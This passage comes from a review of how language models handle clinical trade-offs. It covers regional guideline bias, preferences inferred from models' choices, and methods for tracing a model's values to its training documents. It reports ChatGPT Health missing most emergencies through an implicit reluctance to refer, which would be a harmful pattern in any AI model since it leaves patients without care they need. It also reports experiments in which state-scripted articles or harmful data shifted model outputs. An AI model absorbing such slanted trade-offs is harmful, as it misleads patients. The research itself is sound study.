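In November 2026, Bergamaschi and colleagues reported a larger test in which the prompt named the patient's region. They used *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for doctors that has a US and an International edition. They had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the two editions on 82 topics and pick out differences in areas such as diagnostic cut-offs, first-choice drugs and reasons for surgery. The researchers turned these differences into 731 pairs of cases, each pair with one US version and one International version.

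Seven Gemini models followed the relevant edition more often on the US versions than on the International ones, by an average of 11.1 percentage points. The rates were about 69% and 58%, calculated from the study's other averages.

Letting the models search the web raised the International score by 4.2 points and lowered the US score by 0.4. The gain may have been small because search also returned American and outdated pages. When the researchers supplied the matching edition, the International score rose by 18.9 points to 77.0% and the US score rose to 82.4%, which cut the gap to 5.4 points. Supplying the wrong edition lowered both scores below what the models had achieved with no document. A hospital that attaches guidelines to its prompts therefore needs to be sure it is using the correct edition.

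The models may have made mistakes even with the right edition because each article covers many kinds of patient. In the study's main test, which did not compare regions, Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the advice 92.4% of the time when given the full article and 96.2% when given only the relevant section. A sensible next step would be to try shorter extracts on the regional cases, which Bergamaschi and colleagues didn't do.

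An answer can also use local terms but apply foreign criteria. On International cases, models sometimes mentioned NHS pathways, arranged a transfer by calling 999 or recommended Hartmann's solution (usually called lactated Ringer's in the United States), but still applied criteria more typical of the United States. A British patient who reads "999" has good reason to think that the cut-offs are British too. In the diabetes case, a model could tell the woman to see her GP about a statin that NICE would not routinely offer her. In regulation, a model could similarly price a British road barrier in pounds but use the American value of a statistical life, though nobody appears to have tested this.

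The study has some weaknesses. Gemini models wrote the cases, answered them and graded the answers, and specialists did not check each case. The International edition draws on American guidelines as well as British, European and other ones, so the study may understate how far models are from following purely local guidance. Both editions mainly reflect medicine in rich countries.

### Knowing American guidance or preferring it

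These results may simply mean that models know American documents better. A model that has never learned a French guideline can't follow it, and may know only American advice. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. In the neuroradiology study, the models could follow most foreign guidelines once they were given the text, and the remaining differences between American and foreign guidelines were small enough to be due to chance. The Gemini models also followed an edition from the wrong region when the researchers supplied it. A model with a firm preference for American medicine would not have followed the International edition in the American cases, though it would have followed the American edition in the International ones.

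Bergamaschi and colleagues found a similar problem with old guidelines. In 2025, American cardiologists lowered the ten-year risk at which they recommend drugs for mildly raised blood pressure from 10% to 7.5%. The advice for a 57-year-old man with a risk of 8.4% therefore changed from improving his diet and exercise to also taking a drug. Across 630 cases about recent changes like this, the models often gave the old advice, and supplying the new edition raised their scores by an average of 15 points. The models probably gave the old advice because their training data contained much more of the older text, rather than because of a preference for outdated medicine.

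Ignorance of foreign guidelines doesn't fully explain the tendency to follow American ones. GPT-o3 followed the foreign guideline in 11 cases when the prompt named it, but chose the foreign advice in at most three when the prompt named none. In at least eight cases, it could give the foreign answer but didn't by default. The same calculation gives at least six cases for each of the other two models. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, because naming a French guideline hints that the usual answer is wrong. A better test would first ask a model to state both countries' rules, and then look at its default answer only where it got both right.

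If a model recommends a statin to the woman with a 4.5% risk because it has learned only the American rule, it has still inherited that rule's trade-off. Whether it should follow her own country's rule instead is a separate question. If it should, a model that has never learned the British rule needs to be given the document that contains it, while a model that has learned both may only need to be told where she lives.

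## Measuring a model's trade-offs from its choices

If a model is asked how it weighs a missed disease against a false alarm, its answer may not match its advice, just as GPT-5.5's advice to patients didn't always match the grades it could name. Economists face the same problem with people, so they distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models, comparing the principles they endorse in the abstract with their choices in detailed scenarios.

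The same choice can also be made for different reasons, as when the two doctors both advised the boy against growth hormone. To infer a model's values from its choices, a researcher therefore also needs to know what probabilities the model assigns to the possible outcomes.

### From decisions to costs

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a patient to a model and ask only for the probability that the patient has a certain disease. Separately, they describe the same patient and ask whether the model can make a decision and, if so, what it is. The model can diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. After repeating this for many patients, they look for the costs that best explain the model's decisions.

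There are three costs: *F* for a false alarm, *M* for a missed disease and *D* for deferring. If the model puts the probability of disease at *p*, the expected cost of each action is:

- diagnose: (1 − *p*) × *F*
- rule out: *p* × *M*
- defer: *D*

A perfectly consistent decision-maker would always choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Models are less consistent than that, so Yamin and colleagues use a formula in which a cheaper action is only more likely:

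probability of an action = e^(−its expected cost / *β*) / sum of e^(−expected cost / *β*) for all three actions

*β* measures how random the model's choices are. When it is close to zero, the model nearly always picks the action with the lowest penalty, and when it is very large, the model picks almost at random.

Suppose a model gives three patients probabilities of 5%, 30% and 70%. It rules out the disease in the first, defers on the second and diagnoses the third. One possible explanation is that *F* is 2, *M* is 8 and *D* is 1, with *β* set to 1. For the second patient, diagnosing then has an expected cost of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, ruling out costs 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, and deferring costs 1. The probability of deferring is

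e^−1 / (e^−1.4 + e^−2.4 + e^−1) = 0.368 / 0.705 = 52.2%

The table compares this explanation with another in which a missed disease is no worse than a false alarm.

| Probability of disease | Model's decision | Chance of that decision if *M* = 8 | Chance of that decision if *M* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Rule out | 56.4% | 63.6% |
| 30% | Defer | 52.2% | 31.6% |
| 70% | Diagnose | 59.6% | 47.2% |
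| All three decisions | | 18% | 9% |

The first explanation is better because it makes the model's decisions about twice as likely as the second does. Using data from far more than three patients, a computer searches for the penalties that make the model's decisions most likely. With the first set of penalties, a perfectly consistent model would rule out the disease when its probability is below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50% and defer in between.

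Choices show only the ratios between the costs. Multiplying all three costs and *β* by ten leaves every exponent in the formula unchanged, so decisions can't show whether a cost is 2 or 20. Yamin and colleagues therefore fix *β* at 1 and report *M* / *F*, which is 4 in the example, and *D* / *F*, which is 0.5. For the same reason, the method can't express the cost of a missed diagnosis in pounds or QALYs unless money or QALYs are among the outcomes.

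### Reported costs and fitted costs

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all from 2025. In four tasks, the models had to identify structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, fever in children, and colic in crying infants. The researchers also asked the models how bad the possible errors were relative to each other, once for the disease in general and once for particular patients. They then checked how often a model's decision minimized expected harm, given its own estimate of the probability of disease and each set of answers about the errors.

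| Model | Costs reported in general | Costs reported for the patient | Costs fitted to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

The fitted costs matched more decisions than the stated costs did for every model, but the comparison favours the fitted costs. The researchers tested them on the same decisions used to fit them, and describe no test on new patients. This advantage is probably modest, since there were so few numbers to fit. A bigger problem is that the researchers asked the models what the relative costs "should be". A doctor who orders too many scans could answer that question sensibly and still order too many. The gap may therefore be between a model's ideals and its behaviour, and does not necessarily mean that the model is bad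 at describing its own behaviour.

The averages also combine tasks with very different results. On diabetes, fitted costs matched 87% of decisions and costs reported in general matched 29%, a much wider gap than on the other three tasks. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the two figures were 99% and 0%. Some models deferred on almost every patient, so their decisions are easy to predict but give little evidence of how they rank the two errors. Asking a model for its trade-offs is unreliable, but it isn't always worse than inferring them, since on the other three tasks Llama's reported costs for the particular patient matched more of its decisions than the fitted costs did. This is possible because the fitting procedure maximises the probability of the whole set of decisions, not the number of matches.

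The fitted costs depend on the model's stated probabilities, which could be wrong or unstable. Adding random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%, and averaging five answers to the probability question changed it by less than 2%. Random errors in the probabilities don't seem to matter much, but systematic ones could. Suppose a model reports 30% for patients whose true risk is 10%, and acts when its reported probability is above 30%. Its apparent cost ratio is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, but in practice it would be treating a missed disease as nine times as bad as a false alarm (0.9 / 0.1).

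### Setting the costs in the prompt

If a model had a stable set of costs and could replace them on request, a hospital could state its own in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues tested this by adding costs to the prompt and estimating the implied ratios again. The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to end up close to the target, while GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to move too little. Llama was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move in the wrong direction.

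The researchers also predicted how much each prompt would reduce the overall penalty for the model's errors. Their predictions correlated only moderately with the actual improvement (0.56, where 1 is perfect) when they assumed that the model had fully adopted the new penalties. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the penalties the model had really adopted. The models' behaviour was therefore fairly predictable, but it often followed penalties other than the requested ones.

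When models were given the true probability of disease, they deferred less, as if deferring now had a higher cost. The information should have corrected their beliefs without changing their costs. Even giving a model its own earlier estimate made it more decisive. The implied cost ratio therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. A retrieved guideline that quotes a patient's risk might change how willing a model is to commit to a decision, even if the guideline contains no new trade-off.

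Newer models are better at following instructions about how serious each type of error is. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) applied the method to emergency triage, where the decision is whether to send a patient to hospital immediately. They tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at three reasoning levels each. In one set of prompts, they told the models how serious a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary referral, with ratios ranging from 100 to one hundredth. GPT-5.4 followed these ratios closely, as did the DeepSeek models when they could reason first. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction, but by less than the ratios required. GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and the DeepSeek models without any reasoning hardly adjusted.

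When the prompt gave no ratio, the models generally treated a missed emergency as worse than an unnecessary referral, but how much worse varied between models and between reasoning levels of the same model. A hospital that changed only the reasoning level could therefore change how many patients the model sent to the emergency department.

The triage study responded to an earlier test by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only 48% of emergencies while sending about 10% of other patients to hospital. GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran the service, ranked patients well by risk, so Yamin and colleagues attribute much of the failure to an implicit reluctance to refer. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies.

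However, that improvement did not bring more unnecessary referrals. A change in values alone should have increased both necessary and unnecessary referrals, because a lower threshold means referring more healthy patients as well as more sick ones. The instruction therefore seems to have also made the model's decisions more consistent with its own probabilities. Yamin and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, because that version was no longer available and its instructions were secret.

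Older models could respond wrongly to a trade-off because of how it was worded. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, gave four models from 2024 the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of diabetes was high or low. The prompts stated how bad a missed case was relative to a false alarm, using 11 ratios and three phrasings. To pass, a model had to move towards "high" as missed cases became relatively worse, and towards "low" as false alarms did. Only two of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing passed, both pairing a larger model with the original phrasing. When the prompt described a missed diagnosis as a given number of times "more serious than an unnecessary alert", Llama 3.1 70B moved towards "low" as that number rose.

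Liu and colleagues could tell from the models' internal activity which error the prompt had described as worse, although the signal may partly have reflected the different words in the prompts. A model can evidently take in a trade-off from a document without applying it.

### Fifty dilemmas and 25 physicians

A cost ratio suits a choice between two kinds of error, but many medical decisions involve things that are harder to count. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces ValuePrism, a set of 50 dilemmas in which both available recommendations are medically reasonable, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected more than half of the drafts and edited about half of those they accepted.

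Each recommendation has a label for each of four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (helping the patient), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. The label is +1 if the recommendation promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting the second recommendation's labels from the first's gives a difference, *Δ*, for each value. A regression then finds the weights, *w*, that best explain a person's or model's choices:

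ln(odds of choosing the first recommendation) = sum of *w* × *Δ* for the four values

In a simplified version of the psychiatric case, suppose that holding the patient promotes beneficence and violates autonomy, while discharge promotes autonomy and is otherwise neutral. Relative to discharge, holding then scores +1 on beneficence and −2 on autonomy. If a doctor's weights are 0.5 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy, the log odds of holding the patient are 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, a probability of about 18%. The researchers infer the weights from the choices, then convert them into shares that add up to 100%.

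Twelve models answered each case ten times, and 25 American physicians answered each case once. The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither recommendation got more than 70% of their votes. Each model rarely varied its answers. Eleven of the 12 gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases, and the models were about as consistent on cases that split the physicians as on the others. In their written explanations, the models usually mentioned values on both sides before reaching the same recommendation each time.

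This suggests that models do more than reproduce the mix of opinions in their training text. The researchers used a temperature of 1, at which the answers of a model that accurately predicted that text would have varied as much as the text did. Rewards during post-training may have magnified small preferences, or the training text may have been less divided than the physicians were.

Models that each answer consistently can still disagree with one another. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) put 60 other dilemmas to five models three times each. The models gave the same answer every time in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, though the temperature was set to 0, which discourages variation. On average, any two models agreed on 79% of cases. The advice a patient gets may therefore vary more between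 models than between repeated requests to the same model.

Chandak and colleagues next compared each model's weights with those of the physicians as a group. Eight of the 12 models fell within the distance from the group that covered 95% of individual physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy a weight of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the physicians.

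A model can fall within the physicians' range fairly easily, because each physician gave only 50 answers, one per case. That makes the individual estimates noisy, which widens the range. For 14 of the 25 physicians, the researchers couldn't rule out equal weights on all four values. The physicians were also volunteers, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, so they may not represent American doctors, let alone doctors elsewhere.

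The labels are partly a matter of opinion. When eight physicians relabelled the cases without seeing the original labels, pairs of physicians agreed on only 59% of labels on average. Most disagreements were about whether a recommendation affected a value at all, rather than whether it promoted or violated that value. A doctor who thinks involuntary treatment has nothing to do with justice will interpret the same choice differently from one who thinks it is unjust.

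After the weights were refitted with the new labels, the models largely kept their order by distance from the physicians. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were still the closest, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest. But the value with the largest weight stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, and the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only two. ValuePrism is therefore better evidence that GPT-5.2 chooses differently from these physicians than that it puts any particular value first.

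### Exchange rates between lives

Researchers can ask a model to compare outcomes directly instead of labelling values in advance. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of lives in different countries, and asked which they preferred. The models had to answer "A" or "B". They were asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, because a model with no clear preference would often favour one letter.

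They gave each outcome an average utility, *μ*, and an amount of random variation, *σ*. The probability of preferring outcome *x* to outcome *y* is then

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. Equal averages give 50%, and a gap as large as the denominator gives about 84%. For each country, the researchers then fitted a curve relating the utility to the number of lives, *N*:

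utility = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which their utilities are equal. If both countries have the same *a*, one life in the first is worth e^((*b*₁ − *b*₂) / *a*) lives in the second. By this method, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, treated one Japanese life as equal to roughly ten American lives.

Dividing by a small *a* can make a slight preference look large. If *b* differs by 0.23 between two countries, the exchange rate is about 1.3 when *a* is 1 and about 10 when *a* is 0.1. A model that barely distinguishes between ten lives and a hundred could therefore appear to value one nationality ten times as highly as another. It is unclear how much this affected the result for GPT-4o.

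Results also depend on whether the model is forced to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that GPT-4o favoured lives in some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but consistently valued them equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. Mazeika and colleagues could reply that a model may have learned to call all lives equal while still leaning one way when pressed. That leaning would matter in deciding which patient gets the only available organ, but it is weak evidence of what a model would tell a user who hadn't forced it to choose.

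*Mind the Gap* (2026) found that offering a neutral option can change the apparent relationship between stated and revealed preferences. When models could give neutral answers about abstract values, their remaining stated preferences better predicted their forced choices in scenarios. When they could also give neutral answers in the scenarios, many answered mostly "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the relationship disappeared or reversed. The size of the gap that a self-report study finds could therefore depend partly on how it handles indifference.

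Consistent answers to paired questions don't guarantee matching behaviour either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models. These utilities predicted 94% of the models' other choices on average, but the paper reports a gap between them and the models' behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) argues that most such studies measure stated preferences, since the model never faces the consequences of its choice. In its own experiments, 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. By that standard, decisions about imaginary patients, including those in the studies of diagnosis and triage, are also close to stated preferences.

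Exchange rates with money are even less reliable. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether a single stable utility in dollars could reproduce models' numerical judgements, and found that it could not. A researcher who asked a model what a QALY was worth might therefore get a figure inconsistent with the model's other answers.

### Searching for a tipping point

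Comparing many pairs of outcomes takes a lot of questions, most of them far from the point where a model switches from one option to the other. Cohen, Littor and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring risk preferences in large language models using adaptive binary search*, used each answer to choose the next question. They put the model in the role of an incident commander who could try to rescue either 40 people with a 60% chance of success or *N* people with a 40% chance. Both options save 24 people on average when *N* is 60.

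The researchers started with *N* at 60. If the model preferred the safer option, they doubled *N*, and if it preferred the riskier one, they halved it. Once they had found one value that led to each choice, they repeatedly tried the midpoint until the two values were no more than five apart. For example, a model that chose the safer option at 60 and the riskier one at 120 would next face 90. Because answers vary, they asked the model 50 times at each step and used the average.

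Six of the eight models switched at a median of 58 to 62, close to the point where the two options save the same number of people on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched at 74, so it chose the riskier option only once that option saved an average of 29.6 people, 5.6 more than the safer one. When the prompt stated the average for each option, Sonnet's tipping point fell to 66. The model could have calculated these averages itself, so its apparent caution depended partly on how the prompt presented the options. Claude Haiku 4.5's tipping point also fell, from 80 to 62, but this change could have been due to chance.

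The format may exaggerate weak preferences. Models had to divide seven points between the options, so they could not split them evenly, and 59% of answers were four to three. Cohen and colleagues also used only one pair of probabilities, so a model that appears neutral here might be cautious when the riskier option has a 5% chance of success.

A similar search could find the ten-year cardiovascular risk at which a model starts to recommend a statin. A researcher would describe the same patient with different risks, each time testing the midpoint between the highest risk that got "no statin" and the lowest that got "statin". Five steps would narrow a range of 0% to 20% to less than one percentage point. Repeating the search with several wordings would show how much the cut-off depends on the prompt. None of these studies ran such a search for a published guideline.

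Even a precise cut-off would not show where the model got it, because a model can agree with a guideline without having inherited anything from it. But the triage results are evidence against the simplest account of inheritance, in which a model copies one fixed ratio from its training documents. Changing the reasoning level changed the ratio, although the training documents stayed the same.

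## Tracing a trade-off to the document it came from

Suppose a 60-year-old smoker with a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 12% asks a model whether to take a statin. The model recommends one and correctly cites the US Preventive Services Task Force, which recommends statins for people like him at 10% or more. But the model gives the same answer and citation when he changes the risk in his question to 8%, where the Task Force would leave the choice to him. The model may have learned its cut-off from thousands of web pages that repeat the cardiologists' old figure of 7.5%. In that case, a different Task Force recommendation would not have changed the model's advice, so the model did not inherit the trade-off from the document it cited.

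The model's wording might also match a hospital leaflet that had no effect on the cut-off. The document a model cites, the one its answer resembles and the one that caused the answer may therefore all be different. A model inherits a value judgement only from the document that caused its answer, which is the hardest of the three to identify.

### Asking the model for its source

Models are poor at naming the guideline behind a recommendation. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduced CPGBench, a test built from 32,155 recommendations in 3,418 guidelines. For each recommendation, a language model wrote a conversation in which a doctor applied it. Eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025 were asked to identify the recommendation and give the guideline's title. In a separate test,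 the conversation stopped just before the doctor's advice, and the models had to continue it.

| Model | Spotted the recommendation | Named the guideline | Gave matching advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 30% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 13% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 8% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 5% | 22% |

GPT-5 gave advice that matched 63% of the recommendations but could name the guideline for only 30%. For at least a third of the recommendations, it gave the right advice without being able to identify the source. Only the naming task showed the models the recommendation. The naming scores may still be slightly too low, because several guidelines can contain the same advice and a model that named a different one could have been marked wrong.

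A developer could try to improve citations by giving every training document an identifier and teaching the model to include the right one in its answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that Khalifa and colleagues trained models in 2024 to cite documents from their pre-training data. This method requires changing how the model is trained, so it doesn't help with a finished model. The model also learns to write identifiers the same way it learns to write anything else, so it could attach the Task Force's identifier to any advice about statins, including advice it learned from another source.

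### Matching the words of an answer

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds the longest runs of words in a model's answer that appear verbatim in the model's training data. It keeps the most distinctive runs and shows up to ten documents for each. The tool can search all the training data of the institute's OLMo models because the institute publishes it. For one of these models, the data contains 3.2 billion documents, and a search takes about 4.5 seconds.

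Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer or as support for it. A stock phrase about discussing risks and benefits could match ten leaflets that had no influence on the recommendation. Paraphrase can also hide the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code and found that renaming the variables broke up the matches, so the true source no longer came first in longer passages. A guideline's cut-off of 10% could similarly reach a model as "one in ten over the next decade". Some trade-offs, such as a model's reluctance to send patients to the emergency department, have no wording to match.

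### Estimating what a document changed

Influence functions try to identify which training documents caused a model's answer. They estimate, without retraining the model, how the answer would differ if a document had been left out of training.

A "model" with only one adjustable number, its statin cut-off, shows how they work. Suppose training picks the cut-off *c* that minimises the average of ½(*c* − *d*)², where *d* is the cut-off in each document. If three documents have a cut-off of 10% and two have 5%, the result is their average, 8%. The estimated effect of removing one of *n* documents is

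change in *c* ≈ (1 / *n*) × gradient / curvature

The gradient is how quickly that document's penalty grows as *c* rises, which for a 5% document is 8 − 5 = 3. The curvature is how quickly the average gradient changes as *c* rises, which here is 1. Dividing the gradient by the curvature and by the number of documents gives 3 / (1 × 5) = 0.6, so removing the document should raise the cut-off to 8.6%. Retraining on the other four documents gives 8.75%, close to the estimate. The method is less accurate for groups of documents. Adding the estimates for both 5% documents predicts a cut-off of 9.2%, but retraining without them gives 10%.

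Real models have millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and the curvature is a table with a row and a column for each. This table is too large to calculate with exactly, so researchers approximate it. The method also assumes that training continued until no small change could improve the model, which is rarely true. For guidelines, repetition may be a bigger difficulty. If 10,000 pages repeat the 7.5% cut-off, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each page gets a score near zero even if together they determined the answer.

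Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions against retraining. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or supported a particular fact, then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly for the model that had seen them. For the easiest construction, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained it. For facts, the best figure was 35%. One method, applied to a model trained on Wikipedia, mostly picked sentences that mentioned only half the fact, such as Paris but not France.

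Removing documents and retraining is more direct, but the results can still be hard to interpret. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences from Wikipedia that they had identified as supporting particular facts, the model's accuracy on those facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model may have relied on related text, used sentences the filter missed or guessed well. A researcher who deleted a guideline, retrained a model and saw no change in its cut-off could not rule out the same explanations.

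### Tracing values instead of facts

A value rarely depends on one answer, so in *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) traced traits instead of single answers. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to a trait such as "evil", then estimated how much each training example strengthened it. They had trained the models on data in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice. Retraining without the highest-ranked examples made the models markedly less evil, and worked better than using ordinary influence functions to choose which examples to remove.

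Ordinary influence functions could easily pick out training data that matched a response's incidental subject matter. When a model gave violent advice about revenge and briefly mentioned identity checks and privacy rules, they picked out data about legal terms and tax relief, while Kowal and colleagues' method picked out data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. To apply that method to statins, a researcher would need to find a pattern for something like "how much the burden of a daily pill counts", which may be harder to isolate than a pattern for evil. Guidelines also make up far less than half of a model's training data.

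In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) traced an emphasis on animal welfare to particular Wikipedia edits. They collected 125 edits by volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to articles about restaurants, supermarkets and politicians. They then trained a small Llama model on text from 118 of the edits and 118 random Wikipedia passages. They did this five times, with the data in a different order each time. In every run, the ten documents with the most influence on how the model handled questions about animal welfare were all edits. For other questions about the same companies and people, only four to six of the top ten were edits.

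Brazilek and colleagues conclude that the edits have already shaped how the largest models handle animal welfare, but their evidence does not establish this. The random passages were not about animals, so the result may show only that text about animal welfare helps a model predict other text about animal welfare, whatever its slant. They also measured effects on prediction, which may differ from effects on advice. The edits that most influenced prediction tended to contain concrete, dated commitments, such as a supermarket's promise on cage-free eggs. However, *Assert, don't describe* (2026) tested how models reason about animals after training and found that moralised wording changed that reasoning more than concrete description did.

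Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *State media control influences large language models*. They gave Llama 2 13B extra pre-training on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. They trained other copies of the model on unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date, or on random Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other texts also made the answers more favourable, but less so. Because the scripted and unscripted articles covered the same events, subject matter alone can't explain why the scripted ones had a larger effect.

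The same study shows why an institution's text is hard to remove from training data. About 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training collection, shared long passages with state-coordinated media, but only 12% of these came from a known government or news site. If WHO's advice spreads similarly, deleting WHO's own pages would leave most copies in place.

### Clues from disagreements and revisions

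Outsiders usually can't search or change a commercial model's training data, but they can compare its recommendations with different institutions' guidelines. If two bodies set very different cut-offs and the model's recommendation changes close to one of them, that body's documents are the likelier source. For example, American guidelines recommend a statin to people aged 40 to 75 with diabetes whatever their cardiovascular risk, while NICE uses a ten-year risk threshold of 10%. A model that starts recommending statins to these patients at about 10% has probably not learned the American rule.

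The model has not necessarily learned NICE's rule either, because 10 per cent is also the Task Force's cut-off for people in general, and a round number that a model might produce by itself. An unusual figure, such as NICE's multiplier of 1.7 for the most severe diseases, would be better evidence of the source. Many conflicts between guidelines also provide better evidence than one. On brain and spine scans, three models each followed American guidance in at least 27 of 30 conflicts. A model that chose at random would do so only about four times in a million. That rules out luck, but the models could still have some other preference that happens to favour American advice.

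Waight and colleagues ran a political version of this test for 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. They asked commercial models about each country's government in English and in the local language. The less free a country's media, the more favourable the answers in the local language tended to be. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. Countries with controlled media differ from others in many ways, so the correlation is persuasive mainly because it fits the results of the training experiment.

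The date of a revision can also help trace a trade-off to its source. In 2024 the Task Force lowered the age at which it recommends starting regular mammograms from 50 to 40. Suppose models trained before the change recommend starting at 50 and models trained afterwards recommend starting at 44. Newer models might recommend more screening in general, so a researcher would also check a test whose recommended starting age had not changed. If the newer models recommend starting that test one year earlier too, the revision accounts for five years of the six-year drop for mammograms. Dividing those five years by the guideline's ten-year change gives a degree of inheritance of 0.5.

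This calculation assumes that a model can't follow a revision before its publication, but Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes did. They examined 20 cases in which its advice matched guidelines published after its release in May 2024, and found four explanations:

- The new guideline had kept a recommendation from an earlier version, such as annual flu vaccination.
- Older literature already contained similar advice. A 2025 recommendation on nutrition in pregnancy after weight-loss surgery resembled a 2019 consensus paper.
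- The recommendation called for little more than tact, such as encouraging a reluctant gambler to seek help.
- The marking was too generous. GPT-4o mentioned immunotherapy in general and got credit for recommending a particular drug.

Revisions also tend to follow new evidence. For example, a model's advice on breast cancer screening could have changed because of the rise in cases among women in their 40s, rather than because of the Task Force's revision. NICE's new price range is a cleaner case because it came from a trade deal. If models trained on later text became more willing to recommend treatments costing between £30,000 and £35,000 per QALY, new clinical evidence would be an unlikely reason. But a model might show no change because older decisions still outnumber newer ones in its training data.

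### Comparing models from different developers

Bazerbachi and colleagues compared models from different developers to trace the preference for American imaging guidance to text that American, French and Chinese models share. By the same reasoning, a default that differs between model families must come from post-training, where developers make different choices.

The argument from a shared default assumes that developers train on similar text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. The study compared stances on eight policy issues in the training data of three model families, chosen so that their data did not overlap. The stances in the pre-training collections still had an average correlation of 0.96. The models' own stances correlated with their data at 0.88 on average, and mostly did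 so before any post-training. Different documents can evidently express much the same opinions, though eight issues are few and a correlation doesn't show that the data caused the models' stances.

The argument also assumes that post-training is independent, which is doubtful. Ceron and colleagues could examine post-training data for only one model family, and it leaned the same way politically as the pre-training data, so either could have produced the result. Bazerbachi and colleagues themselves suspect that many of the people who rate answers apply American standards. Developers may also train on answers from other companies' models. The boundary between the stages is also unclear. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) notes that Alibaba used earlier, post-trained Qwen models to filter the pre-training data for Qwen2.5 and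 to write some of it, so values from one model's post-training could enter the next model's pre-training.

Finally, models might reach the same statin cut-off by reasoning from the same trial results, though this is unlikely to explain a preference for one country's guidelines.

The converse argument fails if pre-training differs between families in ways that matter. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two pre-trained models and trained each on its own set of example answers and on the other's. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Models with the same pre-training resembled each other more than models with the same example answers did. By contrast, Bhatia and colleagues found that training on the same example answers moved Llama and Qwen models' stances on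 immigration in the same direction. Which stage matters more may depend on the trait, and a trade-off between harms and benefits has something in common with both cognitive biases and political stances.

Itzhak and colleagues' swap would also work for trade-offs. Suppose model A starts recommending statins at a 10% risk when trained on one set of example answers and at 9% when trained on another, while model B starts at 6% and 5%. Changing the pre-trained model moves the cut-off by four percentage points and changing the answers moves it by one, so most of the difference between the models comes from pre-training. A researcher would still have to find out which documents caused it.

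## Whether facts can be separated from value judgements

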